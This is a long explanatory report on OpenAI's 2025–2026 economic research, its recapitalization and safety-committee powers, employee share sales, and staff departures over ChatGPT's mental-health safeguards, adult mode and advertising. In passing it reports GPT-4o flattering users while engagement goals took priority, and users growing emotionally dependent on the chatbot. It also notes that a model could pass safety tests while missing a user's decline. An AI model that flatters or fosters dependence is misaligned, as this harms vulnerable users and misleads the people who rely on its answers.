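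GDPval also did not measure job losses. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praised the care that hundreds of experts had put into the tasks, but called benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do someone's job. OpenAI had published strong evidence of what its models could do, but much less about the effects on workers who did the same tasks.

### The jobs report of April 2026

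OpenAI's clearest account of both costs and benefits appeared four months after WIRED's article. Richmond (2026), in *The AI jobs transition framework*, sorted 921 occupations by asking up to three questions about each:

1. Can AI do much of the work? If not, the job is likely to see less change in the near term.
2. If it can, will employers need fewer workers? If AI makes a service cheaper and customers buy enough of it to make up for the higher productivity, the job may grow.
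3. If employers do need fewer workers, could the work go ahead with much less human involvement? If so, the job is at high risk of automation. If not, it will be reorganized, probably with fewer people.

AI can do most of a court reporter's tasks, but in most places the law still requires a person to certify the transcript.

Richmond placed 18% of US jobs in the high-risk group and another 24% in the group that would be reorganized and might shrink. A further 12% might grow, and 46% would probably change less. The framework covers 147.9 million jobs, so about 62 million are in the two groups where employment could fall. Richmond warned that these figures were not forecasts of job losses. Even so, a company determined to hide bad news about AI and work would be unlikely to publish the figures.

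Richmond also acknowledged that AI might eventually make some work so cheap and plentiful that extra demand could no longer protect the people who did it. AI could already do nearly all the tasks of online customer service workers, who might owe their jobs mainly to customers who prefer a human.

The method has weaknesses. Richmond used GPT-5.4, one of OpenAI's own models, to estimate how necessary people were in each job and how much more customers would buy if the price fell by 10%. The model's estimates are not always close to economists' estimates. For teachers, its estimate of demand elasticity, the percentage change in demand for each 1% change in price, was between 0.3 and 0.45, ignoring the minus sign. A study of Wisconsin teachers found 0.72. If the model's estimate is too low, the error did not make OpenAI look better, because lower elasticity means AI is more likely to reduce employment.

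Richmond then used data on ChatGPT use to compare the groups. People used ChatGPT about three times as much for work in the high-risk jobs as for work in jobs facing less immediate pressure. OpenAI matched conversations to work tasks and assigned those tasks to occupations without observing or inferring any user's occupation, so some of the use it credited to a job may have come from people who did not hold it. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison without OpenAI's private data.

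The press mostly treated the report as reassurance. OpenAI let Axios see it first, and Axios published *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026). An article carried by Morningstar said the study countered gloomier forecasts and that "just 18%" of jobs were at relatively higher risk, a figure that left out the other 24%. The article also said that reorganization or expansion was more likely than job losses among the 18%, but Richmond had written this about jobs with high exposure to AI in general, and the high-risk group consists of the jobs where those outcomes look less likely.

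### The team's other work in 2026

OpenAI's economic research team described its approach in *The “How” and “Why”*. The team listed layoffs and the distribution of economic power among its subjects and promised to inform the public without overclaiming. Its other 2026 work included a paper on AI agents in the workplace and data on how businesses adopt AI.

In September 2026 the team published a report in its Work at the Frontier series. According to OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), people were using AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and came to use it regularly for some of them. OpenAI suggested that this could broaden jobs. Broader jobs could bring workers more interesting work and better pay, or more duties for the same pay. OpenAI filed the announcement under Global Affairs, the department Lehane led when WIRED published its report.

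Science at the Frontier, published in November, examined how more than 1,800 researchers used ChatGPT during a free pilot. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time*, surveyed participants estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. OpenAI released this result with an offer of free access for more scientists. The figure is weak evidence of time savings, because people can easily misjudge how long their work would have taken without AI.

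Chatterji continued to argue in public against fears of mass unemployment. At the European Central Bank's 2026 forum in Sintra, he said the predicted losses had not happened, even in software development. He recalled that his father, also an economist, had brought a personal computer into his office in 1985 and become more productive instead of losing his job. *AI会带来失业？OpenAI经济学家：不会！* (杨), a Chinese report on the speech, also quotes him warning against both blind optimism and blind pessimism. The story about his father proves little, since a personal computer could not do an economist's job.

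OpenAI also published more speculative work. In *The future of the firm*, Asirvatham and Mokski, two young managers at the company, asked whether AI would widen differences in pay. OpenAI posted their essay on its website with a note that it reflected only their own views.

| Publication | Date | Evidence | What the main result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | September 2025 | Software's classification of ChatGPT conversations | How people use ChatGPT, and its benefits |
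| GDPval | September 2025 | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations | What AI can do |
| Finding on time savings | Late 2025 | An estimate of 40 to 60 minutes saved a day | Benefits |
| Richmond | April 2026 | Three questions about 921 occupations, compared with ChatGPT use | Costs and benefits |
| Work at the Frontier | September 2026 | Workers' use of AI outside their usual occupation | New tasks for workers |
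| Science at the Frontier | November 2026 | ChatGPT use and a survey in a free pilot | Benefits |

This record rules out a complete ban on discussing job losses, at least by April 2026, and better fits a milder version of the allegation. Most of the headline results were about benefits or abilities, and the report that gave the most space to possible losses came out after OpenAI was publicly criticized for avoiding the subject. OpenAI may have published it in response, or the team may already have been planning it.

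### Why the list cannot settle the question

A list of publications doesn't show which papers an employer dropped. Suppose a team begins ten studies, five with good news and five with bad, and its employer quietly drops three of the bad ones. Outsiders see seven papers, including two with bad news, and cannot distinguish this team from one that began only seven. They also cannot see whether the company delayed a paper, a reviewer softened a paragraph, or a researcher avoided a question because it seemed unlikely to be approved.

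Most of the team's results could also be positive because the early effects of AI on its users really were positive, or because OpenAI has far better data on ChatGPT users than on people who lose their jobs. An economist studying layoffs needs records from employers or governments, and chatbot logs are a poor substitute.

OpenAI could make the question easier to answer by registering each study publicly before its economists knew the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Anyone could then check which studies were never published. Records of the company's internal reviews would also help. Without either, the best evidence for the allegation is the testimony of people who worked there, all of it anonymous except Cunningham's.

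### What Cunningham did next

Cunningham joined METR, the nonprofit that had tested o1-preview for OpenAI in 2024. According to METR's page *Tom Cunningham*, he works on measuring AI's abilities and modeling recursive self-improvement.

In October 2025, soon after leaving OpenAI, Cunningham posted a draft, *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (2025), about conversations at a recent AI conference. The first need he listed was more forecasts of economic effects. He felt bad about scolding others for not doing the work, so he added tentative guesses of his own. A month earlier, OpenAI had declined to predict job numbers in its policy paper.

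He published more in 2026, including two pieces in METR's *Notes*: a July survey of ways to measure AI agents, and an August study with Nate Rush of whether AI had sped up discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and cybersecurity. He had given up access to OpenAI's private data, but the study used public records of discoveries, which other researchers can check.

His largest project since leaving is Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The nine economists ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power for training stopped growing. In their basic model, this happens when

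*a* + (*b* × *c*) > 1

Here the elasticity *a* measures how past improvements in AI algorithms affect the pace of new ones. It is low if the easy ideas are found first. The other two elasticities describe a loop in which better algorithms improve AI models (*c*) and better models speed up the search for new algorithms (*b*). If *a* were 0.4, *b* 0.8 and *c* 0.5, the total would be 0.8, and progress would gradually slow.

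The economists used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall AI ability, to estimate roughly when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. They found that this would happen if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The actual figure had been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but it seemed to be rising. Shortages of data, computing power or human judgment could still weaken this feedback loop.

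Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on rough figures, partly because AI companies keep the better ones private. They therefore listed data they wanted companies to release, such as how quickly their algorithms were improving, how they divided their research spending and what share of technical advances came from AI.

In a note on the project, also titled *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) wrote that AI labs had released a lot of useful data over the previous six months, including in the safety report for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, but could release much more. OpenAI's economic research team now lists recursive self-improvement among its subjects, so Cunningham's former colleagues are well placed to provide some of the missing data, if the company lets them publish.

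## The October 2025 recapitalization and what it changed for safety staff

On October 28, 2025, the month after Cunningham resigned, OpenAI completed its recapitalization. Its business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities. They agreed not to object to the change only after OpenAI had accepted conditions on safety.

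### The structure before and after

OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money for computing power and staff. It capped investors' and employees' profits, and the nonprofit owned everything above the cap, according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), written by legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. If the cap were ten times the investment, someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $10 million.

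In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a public benefit corporation that would run the business without the nonprofit, which would do charitable work in health care, education and science. Ngo, Campbell and Adler opposed this in their court brief, and OpenAI dropped the plan in May 2025. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) compares the plan with the structures before and after it.

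| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | From October 28, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the company's directors and approves safety decisions |
| Mission and profit | Mission came first | Directors would balance the two | Only the mission counts in safety and security decisions |
| Cap on profits | Yes | Not mentioned | No |
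| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right | No special right |

Microsoft received about 27% of the company, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. All shareholders now own ordinary stock with no limit on returns. The Foundation's warrant entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

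The Foundation gave up its claim on extreme profits in return for a large share of the whole company. Outsiders could not tell whether this was a good bargain, because OpenAI had not published the details of the old caps or the full terms of the warrant.

The nonprofit's board also lost its power to end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology by declaring AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that this access now runs through 2032 and includes AGI models verified by an independent panel.

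### The safety conditions

The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors led by Zico Kolter, stayed with the nonprofit. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can require safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. It could block a model's release even if the Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive had both approved the model.

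The committee already had this power under a board resolution of September 15, 2024, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). But OpenAI has now promised two state governments that it will preserve the power, and it must notify California before making any material change. The Foundation and the company also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The resolution was not public, so outsiders did not know the exact limits of the committee's authority.

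On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A director therefore cannot argue that a risky model should be released because a delay would lose the company money, but could still argue that a delay would harm the mission by helping a less careful rival.

This rule clearly covers evidence from the people who test models for dangerous abilities. Not For Private Gain criticized it for not explicitly covering lobbying, where profit and the mission can also conflict. It probably would not cover a dispute over whether to publish a pessimistic study of jobs either, like the dispute Cunningham's colleagues described.

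#### Who would use these powers

At the time of the change, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception, Kolter, could attend that board's meetings as an observer. OpenAI had a year to give the Foundation a second director who was not on the company's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties.

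The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board's firing of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, but his quick return supports Weissman's broader point.

Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If every share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would require the votes of about 90% of the shares it does not own. That would be difficult, but it would become easier if OpenAI issued new stock that diluted the Foundation's stake.

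Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant might make the Foundation favor speed over caution and so bias the committee's decisions. This seems overstated, since the payout depends on the share price after 15 years, not on how quickly it rises, and a serious accident could wipe out the gain. The Foundation's ordinary shares still give it a financial interest in the products its committee may have to stop.

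#### What the attorneys general can inspect

The California agreement gives the state's attorney general several ways to watch OpenAI:

- Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter.
- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission, a material reduction in its own rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
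- The office can hire experts to review those transactions at the Foundation's expense.
- OpenAI must provide the contract that sets out the safety committee's approval right.

The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

These powers are better suited to detecting a change in ownership than a rushed safety test. The agreement does not require OpenAI to send the state each model's risk ratings or the committee's reasons for approving it. Not For Private Gain called for the attorneys general to demand records of important decisions, written at the time.

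The agreement also contains no procedure for employees to take a concern to the committee. Kolter is entitled to the information that the company's directors receive, so an objection that managers never pass to the board might not reach him unless the committee looks for it.

OpenAI must lend the Foundation the employees and other resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board has the final say if they disagree. Not For Private Gain urged the Foundation to give the committee full-time staff and outside experts, because part-time directors could not realistically oversee a company with thousands of employees. Any safety staff lent to the Foundation could work directly for the people with the power to stop a release.

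### What current and former staff said

OpenAI's leaders presented the recapitalization as good for the mission. Bret Taylor, the board chair, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit would be worth more as the business succeeded. The nonprofit would start with a $25 billion commitment to health research and protecting society from AI's risks. On safety, OpenAI had promised before the deal closed that the mission would always guide its decisions.

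Former employees told the judge in an April 2025 court brief that nonprofit control had been a critical condition of their involvement with OpenAI, The Decoder reported. In his declaration, Todor Markov wrote that the company had used its charter, which sets out the principles behind the mission, as a "smoke screen" to "attract and retain idealistic talent". He told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI stock and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. This makes it harder to dismiss his testimony as self-interested, although he worked for a competitor.

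OpenAI cites the ability to "attract and retain the talent needed" as a reason for the new structure, which offered employees ordinary stock with no cap on its value. Markov thought the mission had drawn people in, though the mission and the stock could both matter to the same employee.

Five of the brief's signatories also signed the April open letter against the first plan. Fortune names four more former researchers who signed it: Scott Aaronson, Ryan Lowe, Nisan Stiennon and Anish Tondwalkar. The first plan would have ended nonprofit control, so their signatures do not show what they thought of the final version. In the November statement, Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and three other advocates called the final version "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

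Current employees' views of the new structure are harder to determine. Some reportedly took the results of that autumn's share sale as a "sign of employee confidence", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025), but employees can be confident in the share price without approving of the new structure.

### Selling shares

OpenAI pays its employees partly in stock that normally vests, or becomes theirs, over several years. The company is private, so employees cannot sell the stock on a public exchange, but OpenAI occasionally arranges sales. In late 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell up to $10 million of stock each to the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to Goldman's *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (2024).

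The next big sale closed in early October 2025, almost four weeks before the recapitalization. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported that current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock in a deal that valued the company at $500 billion. The buyers were SoftBank, Thrive Capital, Dragoneer, T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

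More than 600 people took part and received just under $11 million each on average. OpenAI had raised the limit from $10 million to $30 million per person because investors wanted more shares. About 75 people sold the maximum, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Together they received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total.

The accounts differ slightly on who could sell. Fortune (2025) reported before the sale that people needed two years at OpenAI, while The Decoder and SiliconANGLE wrote that they needed to have held their shares for two years. Under either rule, a safety researcher hired in 2024 would not yet have qualified.

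OpenAI had made up to $10.3 billion of stock available, but employees sold only 64% of it. A person familiar with the deal told Ghaffary that this could mean employees had faith in the company's future. They may also have wanted to delay a tax bill, or already had enough cash.

CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees without bringing in outside investors. The company was then valued at $852 billion and considering a public listing. Javier Avalos, who runs the data company Caplight, said that companies come under pressure to provide cash once employees have held fully vested stock for some time, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Some employees prefer to wait for a listing, hoping for a better price, which may be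 why Anthropic's staff sold less in a similar sale than investors had reportedly wanted to buy.

### Vesting rules

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of about 4,000. That was about six times what Google paid before it went public, after adjusting for inflation. Awards to OpenAI's policy and safety staff may have been much higher or lower than this average.

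Many companies make new employees wait a year before any of their stock vests, a rule known as a vesting cliff. OpenAI shortened the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would eliminate the wait, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said the change would encourage new employees to take risks. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, explains that they would no longer have to fear being fired before receiving any stock.

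Suppose a new researcher receives $4 million of stock that vests in equal monthly parts over four years, and resigns after five months. The researcher would leave with nothing under a six-month cliff, but with about $417,000 of stock if there were no cliff. Removing the cliff makes it easier to leave, or to risk dismissal by objecting to something, in the first six months. It makes no difference to someone who has been there for two years.

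*OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) presents the change mainly as a way to win scarce engineers from rival labs. Removing the cliff could attract more people and also reduce the equity they forfeit if they leave within their first year.

### Would people stay or leave?

The safety conditions give risk testers a reason to stay, because a committee outside the company can now stop a release they fear, and state officials have an interest in whether the committee does its job. The conditions may matter less to someone who, like Ngo, distrusts OpenAI's leaders, since the Foundation's board includes most of the company's directors.

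The recapitalization's other terms may lead some staff to leave. Investors can now earn unlimited returns, and a company preparing for a stock market listing has more reason to promise them growth. People who joined OpenAI because its mission came first in every decision may feel that it has changed, even if its safety tests are as good as before. This seems more likely among policy advisers and economists, because the mission-only rule may not protect their work.

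Money could encourage staff to stay or make it easier for them to leave. Unvested stock and the hope of a profitable listing are good reasons to stay, and Ghaffary suggested that the October sale could help OpenAI keep staff whom Meta was offering pay packages worth more than $100 million. But someone who has just sold $10 million of stock can afford to take a much lower salary at a nonprofit. Former employees could take part in the 2024, 2025 and 2026 sales, so people could leave OpenAI and still sell the shares they already owned.

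Each explanation predicts a different pattern of departures. If the guarantees reassured people, risk testers should have become less likely to leave than colleagues whose work the guarantees do not cover. If commercial pressure drove people out, more of them should have cited products or revenue when they resigned. If people had been staying for the money, departures should have risen soon after a share sale, particularly among those with at least two years at the company.

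The timing makes these effects hard to separate. The big share sale closed in the same month as the recapitalization, and OpenAI abolished the vesting cliff less than two months later. A rise in exits that winter could have come from the new structure or from several hundred people having just become rich.

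## Departures linked to advertising, emotional reliance and adult content in ChatGPT

Within four months of the recapitalization, OpenAI lost three people whose work affected users' experience of ChatGPT. Andrea Vallone, the head of model policy, left at the end of 2025. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president of product policy, in January 2026. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had helped shape how the company built and priced its models, resigned on February 9. Only Hitzig publicly gave OpenAI's plans for ChatGPT as her reason for leaving.

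### The shift of resources to ChatGPT

On February 3, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. Ten current and former employees described the change, according to The Irish Times' reprint, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026).

Researchers at OpenAI have to ask top executives for computing power. Several people close to the company said executives had recently refused many requests from researchers not working on language models, or granted too little to test an idea properly. The teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E felt neglected. A former senior employee said people outside the main projects always felt like "a second-class citizen".

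In December 2025 Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's model on independent tests. OpenAI also had to show investors that it could earn enough to justify its $500 billion valuation.

Mark Chen, the chief research officer, rejected the employees' description. He told the Financial Times that most of OpenAI's computing power and investment still went to long-term, foundational research, and that the company had hundreds of projects on questions beyond any single product.

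Both accounts could be true. Neither side gave figures, but if long-term research fell from, say, 80% of the company's computing power to 60%, it would still have the majority, and the researchers who lost computing power would notice. Chen may also count long-term work on language models as foundational research, which would not help someone studying video. The video team's complaint looks stronger in hindsight because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) noted.

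The Financial Times named three people who had left over the shift: Vallone, Tom Cunningham and Jerry Tworek, a vice president of research. That explanation fits Tworek best. He left in January after seven years to pursue what he called "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". His subject was continuous learning, in which a model learns from new data while retaining what it learned before. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had refused him more staff and computing power. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, thought language models were a more promising approach, so the disagreement was partly scientific.

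Cunningham complained that research was turning into advocacy, which more computing power would not have fixed. The explanation is weakest for Vallone, because she worked on ChatGPT's behavior and would not obviously lose from a shift toward ChatGPT.

### Andrea Vallone and users in distress

Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and built its model policy research team. Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that she worked on the release of GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. She also helped develop training methods such as rule-based rewards, which score a model's answers against written rules.

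In her last year she led research on how a model should respond to users who showed early signs of mental distress or relied on it too much emotionally. She described this on LinkedIn as a question with "almost no established precedents". It is hard because a chatbot that ends the conversation when someone mentions suicide may abandon a person who needs help, while one that is always warm and available may encourage a lonely person to give up on other people.

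#### How many users were affected

On October 27, 2025, the day before the recapitalization, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how often these conversations occur. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, using a figure of 800 million weekly users.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Possible suicidal planning or intent | Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT |
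|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Number of people each week | 560,000 | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* put the total at roughly three million people with signs of "serious mental health emergencies". That is roughly the sum of the three groups, but OpenAI warned that some users belong to more than one. If the groups overlapped completely, the total would be 1.2 million. OpenAI also did not describe emotional attachment as an emergency.

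The estimates are also uncertain because even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when a condition is rare. Suppose that 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and said its figures might change materially as its methods improved.

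#### Whether the answers improved

OpenAI published the estimates when it announced an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company's staff had written detailed guides to good and bad answers in these conversations, had outside clinicians review the guides, and trained the model to follow them.

OpenAI estimated that the update cut the rate of answers that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in conversations about mental health or suicide, and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. It did not give the original rate in ordinary use, so these reductions don't show how often answers still fell short.

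OpenAI also tested the model on deliberately difficult conversations. In automated tests, the updated model scored 91% on conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. Its score rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 92% on other mental health conversations. Clinicians who compared the updated model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers. Both sets of results can be right because they compare the update with different models, but the clinicians' findings are the better guide because they don't depend on OpenAI's grading software.

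More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work. They agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so Vallone's team had to set rules in an area where experts often disagreed.

After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. In October it reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a test of such conversations. Gizmodo reported that experts cited by The New York Times still thought GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over a long exchange. A model could pass a test by refusing every dangerous request and still fail to detect that a user was getting worse.

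#### Her departure

WIRED reported in November 2025 that Vallone would leave at the end of the year. The news came a day after the Times published an investigation into how OpenAI had handled these risks. According to Gizmodo's summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had discussed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter users before its release, but the company gave more weight to performance measures. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reportedly told employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. He set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

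A goal of getting more people to use ChatGPT every day can conflict with a policy of discouraging some of them from depending on it. Two people familiar with Vallone's exit told the Financial Times that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT.

Vallone did not respond to the newspaper. Field quotes two of her LinkedIn posts, one about her work at OpenAI and one about her new job, and she gives no reason for leaving in either passage. The word "impossible" comes from other people, who may have been repeating her opinion or expressing their own.

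In January 2026 she joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Jan Leike, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. She wrote that she was eager to continue her research there and would work on shaping how Anthropic's model Claude behaves "in novel contexts". She did not explain in her posts why she preferred to do this work at Anthropic.

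### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal and the fate of adult mode

Beiermeister opposed OpenAI's planned "adult mode", which would allow sexual content in ChatGPT for adults. The company fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. OpenAI says she discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. It also says the firing was unrelated to any concerns she had raised, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired*. She told the Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

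Altman had announced the adult content feature in October 2025, citing the principle that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". When people objected, he replied that the company was not "the moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). Steven Adler and others publicly asked for proof that OpenAI was ready for the feature.

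OpenAI planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then moved it to early 2026. In late March it shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web, drawing on another Financial Times report, described several problems:

- OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and engineers found it hard to reverse this safely. When they used training data with sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were difficult to filter out.
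- The company relied on software to estimate users' ages, and the software was wrong about 10% of the time in internal tests.
- Members of its advisory board feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. One of them warned of a "sexy suicide coach".
- Some employees could not see how the feature served OpenAI's mission.
- Some investors thought it offered too little money to justify the damage to the company's reputation.

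If the software misjudged the ages of users under 18 as often as those of other users, it would treat 100,000 of every million users under 18 as adults.

The Next Web thought the investors' objection may have been decisive. OpenAI said it would do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do. Vallone, whose work had been close to the subject of emotional attachment, was at Anthropic by then. In September 2026 adult mode still had no launch date, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper.

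OpenAI's retreat from adult mode makes Beiermeister's opposition to it look sensible. The retreat has no bearing on whether the discrimination allegation is true or whether her opposition contributed to her dismissal.

### Zoë Hitzig's argument against OpenAI's advertising strategy

Hitzig had been at OpenAI for two years and was one of Cunningham's co-authors on the 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. She resigned on February 9, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT the same day.

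She explained her decision that week in a New York Times essay, which also appeared in DT Next as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*. She had joined to help the people building AI anticipate the problems it would cause, but gradually concluded that OpenAI no longer seemed to be asking about them. The advertisements confirmed this for her and prompted her to leave, but they were not her only complaint.

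#### What users confide

Hitzig did not consider advertising immoral, and she accepted that it could help pay for AI, which is expensive to run. Her objection began with what people tell ChatGPT. They had discussed their health, relationships and beliefs about God with it, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. In her view, this had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent".

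She argued that advertising based on this archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet had the tools to understand or prevent. Conversations with a chatbot may reveal much more than a search for running shoes would, such as that the person has just been through a divorce, is ashamed of their weight and buys things when they feel low.

*‘Expand thoughtfully’: OpenAI offers ChatGPT ads to new markets*, an article in the marketing trade publication Digiday, agrees with her about the material. It describes ChatGPT's conversations as more intimate than anything Google or Meta built an advertising business on, and says this intimacy makes the data both valuable and dangerous to exploit.

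#### How incentives change

Hitzig expected OpenAI's first advertisements to follow its published rules. She worried that later ones would not, because the company was building a business that would create "strong incentives to override its own rules".

Hitzig gave the example of Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, but later abolished the votes. Facebook presented some privacy changes as giving users more control, but the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, found that they had made some private information public. Hitzig blamed an advertising business that rewarded keeping people engaged above everything else, and stressed that the change was gradual.

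The comparison with Facebook is useful because its promises, like OpenAI's, were voluntary. A company can weaken a voluntary promise a little at a time, and no single change may be large enough to make users leave. But Facebook's history can't establish what OpenAI will do, and OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions and from businesses that use its models.

Hitzig thought this erosion might already have started. She cited reports that OpenAI was trying to increase its daily users, probably by making the model more flattering, and connected this with users who had become dependent on the model. She did not present evidence from inside the company, but Turley's goal of 5% more daily users supports the claim that OpenAI was trying to increase that number.

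That goal also complicates her argument, because OpenAI set it months before it showed any advertisements and so already had other reasons to want people to return every day. A subscription business gains from loyal users too, so removing the advertisements would leave some of the incentive in place.

#### Her alternatives

Hitzig rejected the idea that OpenAI had to choose between advertising and a product only for the rich. She took the problem of access seriously, since the best subscriptions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude cost $200 to $250 a month, and proposed three other ways to deal with it.

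The first was a cross-subsidy, in which profits from one group of customers pay for service to another. A property company that uses AI to write listings, a job people used to do, would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for the public. The US government already requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that keeps service affordable in rural areas and for people on low incomes. If OpenAI alone added a surcharge, its business customers could switch to Anthropic or Google, so this idea probably needs a law that applies to every large AI company.

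Her second proposal would keep the advertisements but give an independent board binding power over them. The board, which would include outside experts and user representatives, would decide which conversations OpenAI could use for targeting, which policy changes were significant and what the company had to tell users. She pointed to German law, which gives workers up to half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, and to Meta's Oversight Board, whose content rulings Meta must follow. She acknowledged that critics doubt the Oversight Board's effectiveness.

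This proposal would fill a gap in OpenAI's new structure. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a dangerous model, but under the agreements with Delaware and California, using private conversations for advertising is not clearly a safety matter. If it is an ordinary business decision, the company's directors may take shareholders' interests into account.

Finally, a trust or cooperative could control users' data and have a legal duty to act for them. In MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, members store their health records on an encrypted platform and decide case by case whether researchers may use them. They also elect an ethics board that reviews each request. This is harder to imagine for an advertising system that makes instant decisions for hundreds of millions of people. Members would have to approve general rules instead of individual uses, which would make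 the cooperative more like the board in her second proposal.

### OpenAI's rules for advertisements

OpenAI had made its own case before Hitzig resigned. On January 16, 2026, Fidji Simo, the head of applications, set out five principles in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026):

1. Advertising must support the company's mission by making AI more widely available.
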